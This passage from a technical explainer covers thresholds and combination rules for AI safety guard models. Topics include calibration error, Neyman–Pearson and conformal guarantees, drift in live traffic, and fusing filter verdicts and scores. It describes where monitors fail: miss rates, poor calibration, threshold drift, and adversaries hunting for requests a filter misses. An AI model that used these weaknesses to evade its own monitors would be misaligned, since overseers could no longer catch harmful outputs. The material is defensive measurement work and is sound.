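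Both rules also need scores that are calibrated for the prevalence in deployment. Developers often train guards on data that is about half harmful, which makes the scores far too high for real traffic. Elkan gives a correction that is easiest to use with odds. The corrected odds are the odds from the score, multiplied by the real odds of harm and divided by the odds of harm in the training data. On the invented service, where harmful exchanges are 1 in 1,000, a score of 0.9 from a balanced training set means odds of 9 × 1/999, or a probability of about 0.009. That is just below the threshold of 0.01 for a miss that is 100 times as bad as a false alarm, which corresponds to an original score of about 0.91. The correction assumes that harmful and harmless items each look the same as they did in training, and that only the prevalence differs.

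The third rule is to set a limit on the false positive rate, place the threshold where the rate on harmless traffic just reaches that limit, and accept whatever recall results. This is the Neyman–Pearson approach, originally developed for hypothesis tests. The scores don't need to be calibrated, but they must tend to be higher for harmful items. With a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 harmless exchanges, the threshold goes near the tenth-highest score. A related method is to fix the refusal rate, as Anthropic did at 0.1% for its Constitutional Classifiers.

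### Whether guard models' scores are calibrated

Researchers often have to calculate a guard model's score from the probabilities it assigns to verdict words such as "safe" and "unsafe". To check whether such scores are calibrated, they usually compute the expected calibration error. They group the verdicts by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group.

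In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured calibration error for nine guard models on twelve test sets. For requests, average errors ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama Guard. For answers, the lowest average was 11.4%, and Liu and colleagues note that researchers typically consider anything above 10% poor. The Llama Guard models and WildGuard gave most of their verdicts with over 90% confidence. On requests written to get around safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, so a guard can classify well even when its scores are unreliable as probabilities.

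Newer guards have the same problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) finds that Qwen3Guard and WildGuard are among the strongest classifiers it tests but have less reliable confidence estimates. LLaDA-Guard, the model the paper introduces, has the lowest average calibration error, at 8.75%. The paper also counts wrong verdicts made with over 90% confidence, the errors that moving a threshold is least likely to correct.

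A common remedy is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw scores by a constant fitted to labelled data. Liu and colleagues found that it worked better than contextual calibration for answers, but worse for requests. Contextual calibration needs no labelled data, and estimates a guard's bias towards one verdict from its output on an input with no content. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that temperature scaling reduced calibration error from 4.3% to 1.5% for a guard that outputs only a label.

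Temperature scaling does not change the order of the scores, so it leaves recall at any given false positive rate unchanged. It also cannot help when nearly all scores are the same. In the same paper, 99.8% of the scores from a guard that writes out its reasoning before its verdict were at zero or one. When its false positive rate was limited to 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall. The written reasoning has probably already determined the verdict by the time the guard gives it, so the probability of the verdict word contains almost no information about uncertainty.

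A low calibration error is not enough to justify a threshold either. A filter that scored every one of the million exchanges 0.001 would be perfectly calibrated but would not distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. The error is also an average over all items, and almost all items in real traffic score far below the threshold, so the error can be low even if scores near the threshold are wrong. The cost rule depends on whether about 1% of the items scored near 0.01 are harmful, and checking this requires labeling many items from that narrow band.

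### How many test items a threshold needs

The budget rule avoids the calibration problem, but a threshold that meets the budget on a test sample may not meet it on later traffic. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 items each and chose, for each dataset, the lowest threshold with an observed false positive rate of at most 5%. About half of these thresholds had a true false positive rate above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several subsets of the data, did no better.

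Their solution is to use a stricter threshold, chosen from the sorted scores of n harmless items that nobody used to train the filter. If the threshold is the k-th lowest of these scores, the probability that the true false positive rate exceeds the budget α is at most

Σ (from j = k to n) of C(n, j) (1−α)^j α^(n−j)

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j items from n. The developer takes the smallest k that brings this below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. With 10,000 harmless items and a budget of 0.1%, the simple method lets 10 of them score above the threshold, but this rule allows only 4. With 100,000 items it allows about 83 of the 100, so a larger sample wastes less of the budget and loses less recall.

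The strictest available threshold is the highest harmless score in the sample, and even that isn't strict enough unless n is at least log δ / log(1−α). With a 5% tolerance, n must be at least 59 for a 5% budget, about 3,000 for a 0.1% budget, and about 6,000 for filter C's false positive rate of 0.05%.

The items labeled harmless must also be harmless. In 10,000 exchanges taken straight from the invented service, about 10 would be harmful. These would tend to have the highest scores and push the threshold up, which lowers recall. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that wrong labels can make the rule of Tong and colleagues set the threshold too high. It adjusts the rule to set a lower threshold while still keeping the actual false positive rate within the budget with high probability.

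The same method can limit misses instead of false alarms by using harmful items in place of harmless ones, but harmful items are much scarcer. Tong and colleagues applied it to forecasts of state-led mass killings, where only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a mass killing. If false alarms were to stay below 40% of the other observations, the lowest limit on misses they could guarantee with 90% confidence was about 20% of the killings.

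*Beyond Red-Teaming* used a simpler way to avoid misses. Besides its Youden threshold, it set a "pessimistic" one at the lowest score of any harmful item in its test set. That set had 100 harmful and 100 harmless items, and the study tested three guards built from language models of different sizes. The precision and recall it reports correspond to these counts:

| Guard and threshold | Harmful flagged, of 100 | Harmless flagged, of 100 |
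|---|---|---|
| BERT, Youden (0.48) | 86 | 6 |
| BERT, pessimistic (0.13) | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-2, Youden (0.37) | 85 | 25 |
| GPT-2, pessimistic (0.15) | 100 | 83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, both (0.80) | 100 | 3 |

For BERT, catching the last 14 harmful items meant flagging 53 more harmless ones. The paper calls the result a zero-miss guarantee, but it covers only the observed data. When the researchers scored 10,000 known harmful items, the lowest scores were 0.070 for BERT, 0.002 for GPT-2 and 0.003 for Llama, all well below the pessimistic thresholds.

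This is not surprising for a sample of 100. If a filter misses a share m of all harmful items, the chance that it misses none of 100 is (1−m)^100. That chance falls to 5% when m is about 3%, so zero misses in 100 is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3% at 95% confidence. The bound holds even though the threshold came from the same 100 items, because it is the extreme case of the rule by Tong and colleagues. On the invented service, 3% would be 30 missed exchanges out of 1,000. For a sample of n harmful items with no misses, the bound is approximately 3/n, so limiting the miss rate to 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmful items without a miss.

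A threshold based on the lowest score also depends entirely on one item, which may be mislabeled. For example, one of the low-scoring exchanges printed in *Beyond Red-Teaming* pairs a sexist prompt with an answer about news articles from Philadelphia. A developer who wanted to filter harmful answers might well label the exchange harmless.

When a test does record misses, the uncertainty in the measured recall is often larger than the differences between filters. If a filter catches 85 of 100 harmful items, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 77% to 91%. If it catches 850 of 1,000, the interval is about 83% to 87%.

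### Methods with statistical guarantees

Recent work on thresholds for language models often uses conformal risk control or Learn then Test, which give guarantees for a wider range of errors. Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss that can only rise, or only fall, as the threshold moves. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies it to the tool calls of AI agents, where a loss is a tampered or otherwise improper field that the guard allows. For a filter's misses, the rule is to raise the threshold as far as possible while

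(misses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

for n harmful calibration items. The added 1 treats the next, unseen item as a miss. With 100 items and a limit of 1%, the rule permits no misses, since 1/101 is just under 1%. This gives the same threshold as the pessimistic method, but with a more modest claim. If many developers each drew 100 items and set thresholds this way, their miss rates would average at most 1%, though some would be well above that.

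Learn then Test gives a guarantee for the individual threshold. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) explains that the method treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis that the risk is too high, and accepts the threshold only if the data reject that hypothesis. Testing many candidates would normally increase the chance that a bad one passes by luck. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) avoids this by starting from the most cautious candidate, stopping at the first failure and keeping the last one that passed. When the risk being controlled is a filter's misses, the most cautious threshold is the lowest. One of the paper's tests adds √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) to the observed error rate and checks that the total is within the limit.

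Suppose a developer has 1,000 harmful items and wants to miss at most 5% of harm, which is a recall target of 95%. The methods for selecting a threshold to meet this target differ in how many of the 1,000 items the filter may miss.

| Method | Misses allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Observed miss rate within 5% | 50 | None; the true rate exceeds 5% about half the time |
| Conformal risk control | 49 | The true rate is at most 5% on average over many calibrations |
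| Rule by Tong and colleagues, applied to misses | 38 | The true rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence |
| Learn then Test with the margin above | 7 | The true rate is at most 5%, with 95% confidence |

The gap between 38 and 7 comes from how the margin is calculated, not from a difference in safety. The margin is valid for any error measured between 0 and 1, so it is very loose for a rare yes-or-no error. Using an exact binomial calculation inside Learn then Test would close most of the gap. The bound in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) has a similar problem because it adds the same margin to the false positive rate. With 10,000 harmless items, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points, so a threshold set for a 0.1% false positive rate would guarantee only that the rate is at most about 1.5%. Reducing the margin to 0.1 points would take about 1.8 million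 harmless items. The paper also notes that controlling false positives alone does not limit the share of unsafe items missed.

A guarantee over all harm can also hide a failure on one type of harm. If 20 of the 1,000 harmful items concerned weapons, the filter could miss all 20 and still meet every limit in the table except the last. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* therefore gives each type of field in a tool call its own threshold and risk limit. Doing the same for categories of harm would require enough examples of each, because with only 20 items, conformal risk control cannot guarantee an average miss rate below 1/21, or 4.8%. The paper pools fields that it cannot certify individually into one high-risk group.

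All of these methods also need scores with enough distinct values. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* compared models on competition mathematics. One model output its confidence in words, which were so coarse that the achieved accuracy moved in steps as the target changed. A guard that outputs its confidence only as low, medium or high would have the same limitation.

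### When traffic differs from the calibration data

All of these guarantees depend on future items coming from the same source as the calibration items. Tong and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and for safety filters it is a serious one. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) uses the term "calibration transfer" for a threshold's ability to keep its intended false positive rate on new harmless traffic.

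*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) measured the effect with two public collections of real chatbot conversations. The researchers set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 harmless requests from WildChat. On similarly filtered requests from LMSYS-Chat-1M, the same thresholds flagged 2.0% to 3.6%. Raising the thresholds to bring the LMSYS rate down to 1% let more requests through. Of 344 requests in one test, gpt-oss-safeguard let through 162 at the WildChat threshold and 270 at the LMSYS threshold, and Qwen3Guard let through 245 and 330. Both thresholds meet a 1% budget on real harmless conversations, so a developer who reports only the budget leaves out much of what determines recall.

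The change can be far larger when the task changes. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested AI-agent guardrails that compare texts for similarity. Its calibrated thresholds flagged none of 192 harmless replies from each of two models, Luna and Sol. By the 3/n approximation, the true false positive rate on that kind of reply was probably below 1.6%. On new request templates and source formats, the thresholds flagged 7.8% of Luna's harmless replies and 35.9% of Sol's. Chance in the calibration sample cannot plausibly explain these increases. The calibrated threshold also reduced recall on Luna's replies from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19, so the developer would have lost most of the detections without getting the low false positive rate.

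Changes in traffic also affect how many doubtful cases a filter passes to human reviewers. *UniGuard* (2026) tested a guard that issued a verdict only when its confidence was above a threshold, which was set so that the guard would handle 80% of cases by itself. On three benchmarks unlike its development data, a version trained without a calibration step handled only 34% to 42%, so reviewers would have received about three times as many cases as planned. A version trained with calibration handled a substantially larger share.

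Another difference arises because people trying to get past a filter look for items unlike those the developer has collected. A recall guarantee based on last month's harmful requests therefore applies much less to someone now searching for requests the filter misses than to the people who sent the original ones.

### How labelling policy moves the operating point

Developers can also change a filter's error rates without changing the threshold, by redefining what counts as harmful. For example, the training data for Aegis, a guard model from Nvidia, has a "needs caution" label for ambiguous items. The Defensive version of Aegis treats these items as unsafe, and the Permissive version treats them as safe.

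When Liu and colleagues tested both versions, the Defensive version had the lower calibration error on HarmBench's harmful requests (50.5% compared with 59.4%). The Permissive version had the lower error on ToxicChat, where most requests are harmless (8.2% compared with 20.5%). Neither was clearly better at classifying answers from ten chat models. The Defensive version had the higher F1 on six models and the Permissive version on three, with one tie. Qwen3Guard users can choose between a strict mode, which counts its intermediate "controversial" label as unsafe, and a loose mode, which counts it as safe.

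Precision and recall depend just as much on how the test data is labeled. Suppose that 2,000 of the invented service's harmless exchanges are borderline, and that filter B flags half of them, producing 1,000 of its 1,998 false alarms. If the developer relabels all borderline exchanges as harmful, B's precision rises from 30% to 65% and its recall falls from 85% to 62%, even though it flags the same exchanges as before. Precision and recall figures for two filters are comparable only if the same policy produced the labels.

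Some datasets leave out many of these cases. To build its training data, *ExpGuard* had three language models assign each item to a category of harm and kept the item only if at least two chose the same category. It discarded items that all three labelled unsafe if each chose a different category. This removed 4.8% of the specialised items. A developer who set a threshold on data cleaned this way would probably see fewer errors than the filter makes on real traffic.

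### Estimating recall on live traffic

The best protection against a misleading test set is to measure the filter on the traffic it will handle. In a shadow deployment, the filter scores live exchanges without blocking any, while existing safeguards stay on. This immediately shows how much traffic each possible threshold would flag. It also avoids the distortion that occurs once the filter is active and blocked users rephrase their requests or leave.

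Precision is fairly easy to estimate from a shadow deployment, because reviewers can label a random sample of the flagged exchanges. Recall is much harder to estimate, because it depends on harmful exchanges that the filter did not flag. Filter B leaves 997,152 exchanges unflagged, and only 150 of them are harmful. If reviewers labelled a random sample of 5,000 unflagged exchanges, they would find fewer than one harmful exchange on average.

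Stratified sampling makes better use of reviewers' time. The developer divides the unflagged exchanges into bands by score and samples most heavily just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be most common. The developer then weights each harmful exchange found by the number of exchanges it represents in its band. The developer in this invented example would not know about the misses.

| Score band | Exchanges | Harmful exchanges missed | Exchanges labelled | Exchanges per label |
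|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 10,000 | 100 | 2,000 | 5 |
| Middle | 87,152 | 40 | 2,000 | 44 |
| Lowest | 900,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 900 |

Reviewers would find about 20 harmful exchanges in the top band, which gives an estimate of about 100 misses there. They would probably find one in the middle band and none in the lowest. The lowest band is still the main source of uncertainty, because finding no harm in 1,000 exchanges is consistent with a harmful share of up to 0.3%, or about 2,700 misses in a band of 900,000. With 850 catches and about 140 misses in the other bands, recall could be as high as 86% or as low as 23%. To limit the possible misses in the lowest band to 100, reviewers would have to label about 27,000 exchanges from it and find no harmful ones.

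A developer can search the lowest band with less effort by using user reports or a slower, more careful filter, but these will miss some kinds of harm too. The developer can also insert known harmful test items into the traffic and count how many the filter flags. This measures recall precisely for those items but gives no information about kinds of harm that nobody thought to include.

Reviewers' mistakes add a further error, and it grows as harm becomes rarer. If reviewers wrongly label a share a of harmless items as harmful and a share b of harmful items as harmless, the measured precision is

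P(1−b) + (1−P)a

where P is the true precision. When both error shares are 10%, filter B's precision of 0.30 appears to be 0.34, and C's 0.58 appears to be 0.56. Filter A's 0.019 appears to be about 0.12, six times too high. Below the threshold the distortion is worse still. If reviewers mistakenly labelled just 1% of B's unflagged harmless exchanges as harmful, the estimate would include nearly 10,000 misses that never happened, and B's recall would appear to be about 8% instead of 85%. A second reviewer should therefore check every supposed miss, especially when reviewers disagree as often as the clinicians in OpenAI's study did.

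These measurements also go out of date as users and their requests change. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) repeatedly compares the average error since deployment with the error expected from the calibration data, and raises an alarm when the difference is too large. The method limits the probability of an alarm when nothing harmful has changed, while trying to detect real changes quickly. But an average since deployment can respond slowly. If a filter missed 15% of harmful exchanges for 100 days and then 50% for 10 days, its running average would rise only to about 18%, assuming similar traffic each day. An average over the last ten days would reveal the change much sooner, but it would use about a tenth as many labels and so vary more by chance.

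## Rules for combining the verdicts of several filters

A developer who runs several filters needs a rule for turning their verdicts into one decision. The OR rule flags an exchange if any filter flags it, and the AND rule flags it only if all of them do. Majority voting falls between the two in strictness. A combination has its own recall and false positive rate, so a developer can score it the same way as a single filter.

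### OR, AND and majority voting

Every combined figure for A, B and C below depends on the assumption that the filters err independently, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Independence means that when one filter misses a harmful exchange, the chance that another misses it doesn't change, and that when one filter flags a harmless exchange, the chance that another flags it doesn't change. Real filters usually violate this assumption because they often misclassify the same exchanges, so the gains below are probably larger than a real developer would get.

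Let two filters have recalls R₁ and R₂ and false positive rates f₁ and f₂. The OR rule misses a harmful exchange only when both filters miss it, and passes a harmless one only when both pass it:

recall (OR) = 1 − (1−R₁)(1−R₂)

false positive rate (OR) = 1 − (1−f₁)(1−f₂)

When both false positive rates are small, the combined rate is almost exactly f₁ + f₂. The AND rule needs a flag from each filter:

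recall (AND) = R₁R₂

false positive rate (AND) = f₁f₂

A majority vote of three filters flags an exchange when at least two of them do:

recall (two of three) = R₁R₂ + R₁R₃ + R₂R₃ − 2R₁R₂R₃

Each of the three products includes the exchanges that all three filters flag, so their sum counts those exchanges three times. The last term removes the two extra counts. The false positive rate follows the same formula with f in place of R.

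Engineers studied this problem in the 1980s for surveillance sensors that could send only their verdicts to a central station. Thomopoulos, Viswanathan and Bougoulias (1987), in *Optimal Decision Fusion in Multiple Sensor Systems*, give the general formula for N equally good detectors when at least k of them must flag:

recall = Σ (from i = k to N) of C(N, i) Rⁱ (1−R)^(N−i)

In one example, each of four detectors has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5%. Flagging content when at least two of them flag it raises recall to 99.95% and lowers the false positive rate to 1.4%.

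Two equally good filters cannot be combined to raise recall and lower the false positive rate at the same time, because OR raises both rates and AND lowers both. Choosing between OR and AND by coin toss returns both rates to those of a single filter. With three filters, a majority vote lowers any false positive rate that was below one half and raises any recall that was above one half. It also lowers any recall that was below one half, so three filters that each catch 40% of harm would together catch only 35%.

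Here is what the rules do on the invented service, where 1,000 of a million exchanges are harmful.

| Rule | Recall | False positives | Precision | F1 | F2 | F5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B alone | 0.85 | 1,998 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| C alone | 0.70 | about 500 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| B OR C | 0.955 | about 2,500 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| B AND C | 0.595 | about 1 | 0.998 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
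| A AND B | 0.81 | about 100 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Two of three | 0.937 | about 126 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The keyword list, A, has by far the lowest precision of the three filters, but it works very well in combination with another filter. Flagging an exchange only when both A and B flag it loses about 42 of B's correct flags but removes about 1,900 of its false alarms, because A flags nearly all harmful exchanges and only one in twenty harmless ones.

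The choice of β now affects which rule scores best, as well as which filter. F2 ranks B OR C slightly below B AND C and well below A AND B, even though it is meant to favour recall. B OR C scores higher than A AND B only when β exceeds about 3.6, and at β = 5 the scores are 0.87 and 0.81. Moving from A AND B to B OR C adds about 16 false alarms per extra catch, which many developers would accept for a serious harm. The majority vote scores higher than both rules until β reaches about 11. Moving from the majority vote to B OR C adds about 130 false alarms per extra catch.

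The figure of one false positive for B AND C depends heavily on the two filters' false positives being independent. If B also flagged a tenth of C's 500 false positives, the combination would produce 50.

Some guard models have an OR rule built in. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) describes a small guard that checks in one pass whether a prompt is safe, which of 14 harm categories it belongs to, and whether it uses a known strategy for getting round safeguards. The guard can mark a prompt unsafe if any of the three checks flags it. Using all three instead of the safety check alone raised F1 from 93.4 to 98.7 on SimpleSafetyTests and from 95.8 to 99.3 on HarmBench, but lowered it from 73.0 to 66.9 on OpenAI's moderation set, which has more borderline prompts.

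The algebra predicts that split. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so the extra flags can't be false alarms there. Zaratiana and colleagues chose the safety judgement plus the harm categories as their default because this combination had the best average F1 over five benchmarks, 87.7 compared with 87.0 for the safety judgement alone. But that average depends on how many of the five consist mainly of harmful prompts. A developer whose traffic is nearly all harmless should probably give the moderation set more weight.

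OR and AND are also easy to confuse when a rule counts votes for "safe" instead of votes for "harmful". *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), which tests a method for restoring safety to fine-tuned models, compared ways of combining the votes of three model judges. Its "optimistic any-vote" rule counts a response to a harmful request as a refusal if any one judge labels it a refusal. This is an AND rule for harm, because a response counts as a failure only if all three judges label it one. On models of one to two billion parameters, the any-vote rule made the recovery of safety look better than a majority vote did. The paper used the majority vote for its main results.

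### Ranking patterns of verdicts

OR, AND and majority voting are only a few of the possible rules. Three filters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, and a rule can either flag or pass the content for each pattern, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers* (Barreno, Cardenas and Tygar, 2007) shows how to find the best rules without trying them all.

For each pattern, the developer divides the share of harmful exchanges that produce it by the share of harmless exchanges that produce it. This is the likelihood ratio for the whole pattern instead of a single flag. If the filters are independent, the ratio is the product of R/f for each filter that flags and (1−R)/(1−f) for each filter that doesn't. The developer then flags patterns in order, starting with the highest ratio.

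| Filters that flag | Harmful exchanges | Harmless exchanges | Likelihood ratio | Recall so far | False positives so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 565 | 0.05 | 11 million | 0.565 | 0.05 |
| B and C only | 30 | 0.9 | 31,000 | 0.595 | 1 |
| A and C only | 100 | 25 | 4,000 | 0.695 | 26 |
| A and B only | 242 | 100 | 2,400 | 0.937 | 126 |
| C only | 5 | 474 | 11 | 0.942 | 599 |
| B only | 13 | 1,897 | 6.7 | 0.955 | 2,497 |
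| A only | 43 | 49,825 | 0.86 | 0.998 | 52,322 |
| None | 2 | 946,678 | 0.002 | 1 | 999,000 |

This order is best because a pattern's likelihood ratio is the recall gained per unit of false positive rate when it is flagged. Flagging the patterns with the highest ratios first therefore gives the most recall for any total false positive rate. Filter C alone doesn't follow this order, because it flags the "C only" pattern and passes "A and B only", whose ratio is about 200 times higher. Swapping the two patterns produces the majority vote, which adds 237 catches and removes about 374 false alarms.

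The formal version of this argument is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Barreno and colleagues use to prove that no rule based on the same verdicts has higher recall at the same false positive rate. With three filters, at most nine rules are worth considering, including the one that flags nothing. These include B OR C and B AND C, but not A AND B or any filter alone. An exchange that only A flags has a ratio below 1, so it is slightly less likely to be harmful than a random exchange.

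If a miss is m times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should flag every pattern on the list whose likelihood ratio exceeds (1−π)/(πm), where π is the prevalence. With m = 100, the cutoff is just under 10, so the system should flag "C only" but pass "B only". This gives the rule C OR (A AND B), which has a total weighted error of about 6,400, compared with about 17,000 for B alone. A developer who knows only that m is between 20 and 300 can still pick B as the best single filter, but needs a narrower estimate to pick the best combination. The two-of-three rule has the lowest weighted error up to an m of about 90, C OR (A AND B) from there to about 150, and B OR C above that.

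For independent filters, the same calculation can be written as a weighted vote. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, to which each filter adds ln(R/f) when it flags and ln((1−R)/(1−f)) when it doesn't. Chair and Varshney (1986) derived this rule for sensors in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*.

| Filter | Added if it flags | Added if it does not |
|---|---|---|
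| A | +2.94 | −2.94 |
| B | +6.05 | −1.90 |
| C | +7.24 | −1.20 |

A flag from C is strong evidence of harm because C rarely raises false alarms. The absence of a flag from A is the strongest evidence that an exchange is harmless because A misses few harmful exchanges. Majority voting gives every filter the same vote despite these differences, but it still does well here because any two flags outweigh the third filter's failure to flag.

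Computing the weights requires each filter's recall and false positive rate, which developers often don't know for live traffic. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* estimates these rates without labels, by comparing each detector's verdict with the combined verdict of all the others. This seems risky for safety filters because an exchange that every filter misses is never counted as a miss, so the estimated recalls would be too high.

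The independence assumption can also put the patterns in the wrong order. *Optimal data fusion of correlated local decisions in multiple sensor detection systems* (1992) extends Chair and Varshney's rule with correction terms for correlations between pairs of detectors, groups of three, and so on. The number of terms per class grows from 4 for three filters to 1,013 for ten.

Barreno and colleagues avoid the assumption by running the filters on labelled data and counting how often each pattern of verdicts occurs in each class. They construct a case in which an item that only the first filter flags is more likely to be positive than an item that both flag. The best rules in that case are to flag an item when only the first filter flags it, to follow the first filter alone, or to flag every item except those that only the second filter flags. AND and OR are both worse. In another case, an item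 that neither filter flags is more likely to be positive than an item that only one flags. No vote with positive weights can express these rules.

A safety team should be cautious about adopting such a rule. It would have to explain why an extra flag made an exchange less suspicious, and the effect might just be noise in the counts. On the invented service, a test set of 10,000 harmless exchanges would contain about one that only A and B flag, and probably none that all three flag. This shortage of examples matters little, since every pattern with two or more flags belongs above the cutoff. The uncertain patterns are "C only" and "B only", which are near the cutoff. If the test set also had 1,000 harmful exchanges, the developer would see about 5 harmful and 5 harmless examples of "C only", and about 13 harmful and 19 harmless examples of "B only". With counts this small, the developer could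 easily rank the two patterns in the wrong order.

Barreno and colleagues tested the method on four standard datasets, one on income and three on thyroid disease. On held-out data, the combination of five classifiers had a better ROC curve than any of the five alone. They treated a pattern of verdicts seen in only one class as near-certain evidence for that class, which worked better than adding one to every count. The calculation took under a minute with 20 classifiers, but each added classifier doubles the number of patterns, and they estimate that 40 would take almost a year and a half. Few developers run that many filters, so they are likely to run out of labelled harmful items before computing time becomes a problem.

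### The convex hull and random choice between rules

The same reasoning applies on the ROC plot. In *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments*, Provost and Fawcett mark each filter's operating point and draw the convex hull, a line stretched over the top of the points from the bottom left corner (flag nothing) to the top right (flag everything). For any measure that never gets worse when recall rises or the false positive rate falls, some point on the hull does at least as well as every available filter. Expected cost and F-beta both meet this condition, so a developer can discard a filter below the hull without choosing β or a cost ratio.

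The slope of the hull gives the exchange rate. Two operating points have the same expected cost if the line between them has slope

c_FP(1−π) / (c_FN π)

where c_FP and c_FN are the costs of a false positive and a false negative. From C to B the slope is 100, and from B to A it is about 2. A cost ratio between 20 and 300 corresponds to slopes between 50 and 3.3, and all of these touch the hull at B, which is why B was the best single filter for that whole range.

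A developer can also reach points on the hull between two filters by choosing at random which filter checks each exchange. Suppose the false positive rate must not exceed 0.1%, and the rates are 0.05% for C and 0.2% for B. The developer can send a random third of exchanges to B and the rest to C. The combined false positive rate is then 0.1%, and recall is 0.75, compared with 0.70 for C alone.

Choosing randomly between filters can meet a limit on reviewers' time in the same way. Provost and Fawcett prove that if a workforce can handle K cases, the hull gives the best K cases for any K. If reviewers could handle 2,000 exchanges per million, B would send them too many and C too few, but routing about half of the exchanges to each filter would fill their time.

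Choosing a filter at random for each request is a useful benchmark but an awkward way to run a safety filter, because two users with the same request could get different results, and so could one user who sent it twice. Making the choice depend on the account would at least keep each user's results consistent. Combining the verdicts is usually better. Requiring at least two of the three filters to flag a request gives a recall of 0.937 at a false positive rate of about 0.013%, far above the hull of the three filters.

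Barreno and colleagues prove that when the filters err independently, flagging on any filter and flagging only when all agree both lie above the hull of the separate filters. They also show that no rule beats the hull when two conditions hold. The first is that B flags everything C flags and A flags everything B flags, so the filters behave like one filter at three thresholds. The second is that more flags mean more suspicion.

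The hull is a quick check on published rules too. *ConceptGuard* (2025) combines detectors for concepts associated with attempts to get round safeguards, and reports several voting rules:

| Rule | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Token vote | 0.788 | 0.216 |
| Total-fire threshold | 0.700 | 0.236 |
| At least K | 0.828 | 0.412 |

The token vote is better than the total-fire threshold on both counts. *ConceptGuard* presents the at-least-K rule as a middle ground that blocks more harm, but that rule also lies below the hull. A developer who used the token vote and blocked a random quarter of what it passed would match the at-least-K rule's false positive rate of 0.412, with a recall of about 0.84. The difference in recall is small and could be chance, but the extra flags from at-least-K do no better than blocking at random.

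### Combining scores instead of verdicts

Converting a score to a verdict discards information, since an exchange just below the threshold gets the same verdict as one far below it. Thomopoulos and colleagues calculate that with raw measurements from the four detectors with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the central station could achieve 99.98% recall with a 0.1% false positive rate. When it combines verdicts, the figures are 99.95% and 1.4%. As a compromise, they suggest that each detector send a few extra bits to indicate its confidence.

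The best way to use several scores is to rank exchanges by the probability of harm given all the scores. Clémençon and Vayatis note in *Overlaying classifiers* that ranking by this probability, or by any increasing function of it, gives the best ROC curve. The common ways of combining scores are attempts to approximate that ranking.

Comparing the maximum score with a threshold is equivalent to the OR rule with that threshold for every filter, and comparing the minimum is equivalent to the AND rule. Some developers use the maximum on training data. The scores must be on a common scale, because otherwise the filter with the highest scores determines most of the verdicts. Guard models differ widely in calibration, so a developer should correct the scores before taking the maximum.

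Averaging the probabilities reduces the influence of one extreme score, but it does not treat scores as evidence. Suppose two independent, calibrated filters both score an exchange 0.3 when only one exchange in 1,000 is harmful. Each score has raised the odds of harm more than 400-fold. The odds given both scores are the odds from each score multiplied together and divided by the prior odds:

(0.3/0.7)² × 999 ≈ 183

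Two scores of 0.3 give a probability of harm of about 99.5%, although their average is only 0.3. Scores of 0.9 and 0.001 have a higher average, 0.45, but give a probability of only 90%, because a score equal to the prevalence (0.001) adds no evidence. Averaging would therefore rank these two exchanges in the wrong order.

Adding logits avoids this error. A logit is the logarithm of the odds, so adding logits multiplies odds, just as adding the log weights of verdicts did. An equally weighted average of logits gives the same ranking as their sum, but the developer has to set a new threshold. When filters' errors overlap, the filters partly repeat the same evidence, so a plain sum overstates the probability of harm. Unequal weights can help when one filter is more informative or more overconfident than another.

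Cunningham and colleagues combined a probe with a separate classifier in this way, using

z = αz₁ + (1−α)z₂

where z₁ and z₂ are the two logits. The combination let through substantially fewer harmful exchanges than either filter alone at the same 0.1% refusal rate. They chose α on the test set itself, which makes the result somewhat optimistic. But equal weights were nearly optimal, so the choice probably gave only a small advantage. Their production system gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45 on the exchanges that both examine.

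A developer can also train the combiner. *Evaluation without Generation* (2026) looks for image models that someone has specialised to produce child sexual abuse material, without generating any images. It has a classifier for each layer of a model and tries four ways of combining them:

- joining the inputs of all the classifiers and training one linear classifier on the result
- averaging the predicted probabilities
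- averaging with one weight per layer, fitted on held-out data
- stacking, which trains a further model on the classifiers' outputs

A trained combiner can learn that two filters overlap, or that one is reliable only for certain requests. It needs labelled items that none of the filters trained on, because a filter's scores on its own training data are unrealistically good and the combiner would give them too much weight. Barreno and colleagues cite earlier work showing that it can be hard to demonstrate that stacking, or training a combiner, beats the best single classifier. With a few hundred harmful examples, an equally weighted average of logits is a sensible starting point, and a more complicated rule is worth using only if it performs better on new data.

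### Why thresholds need joint tuning

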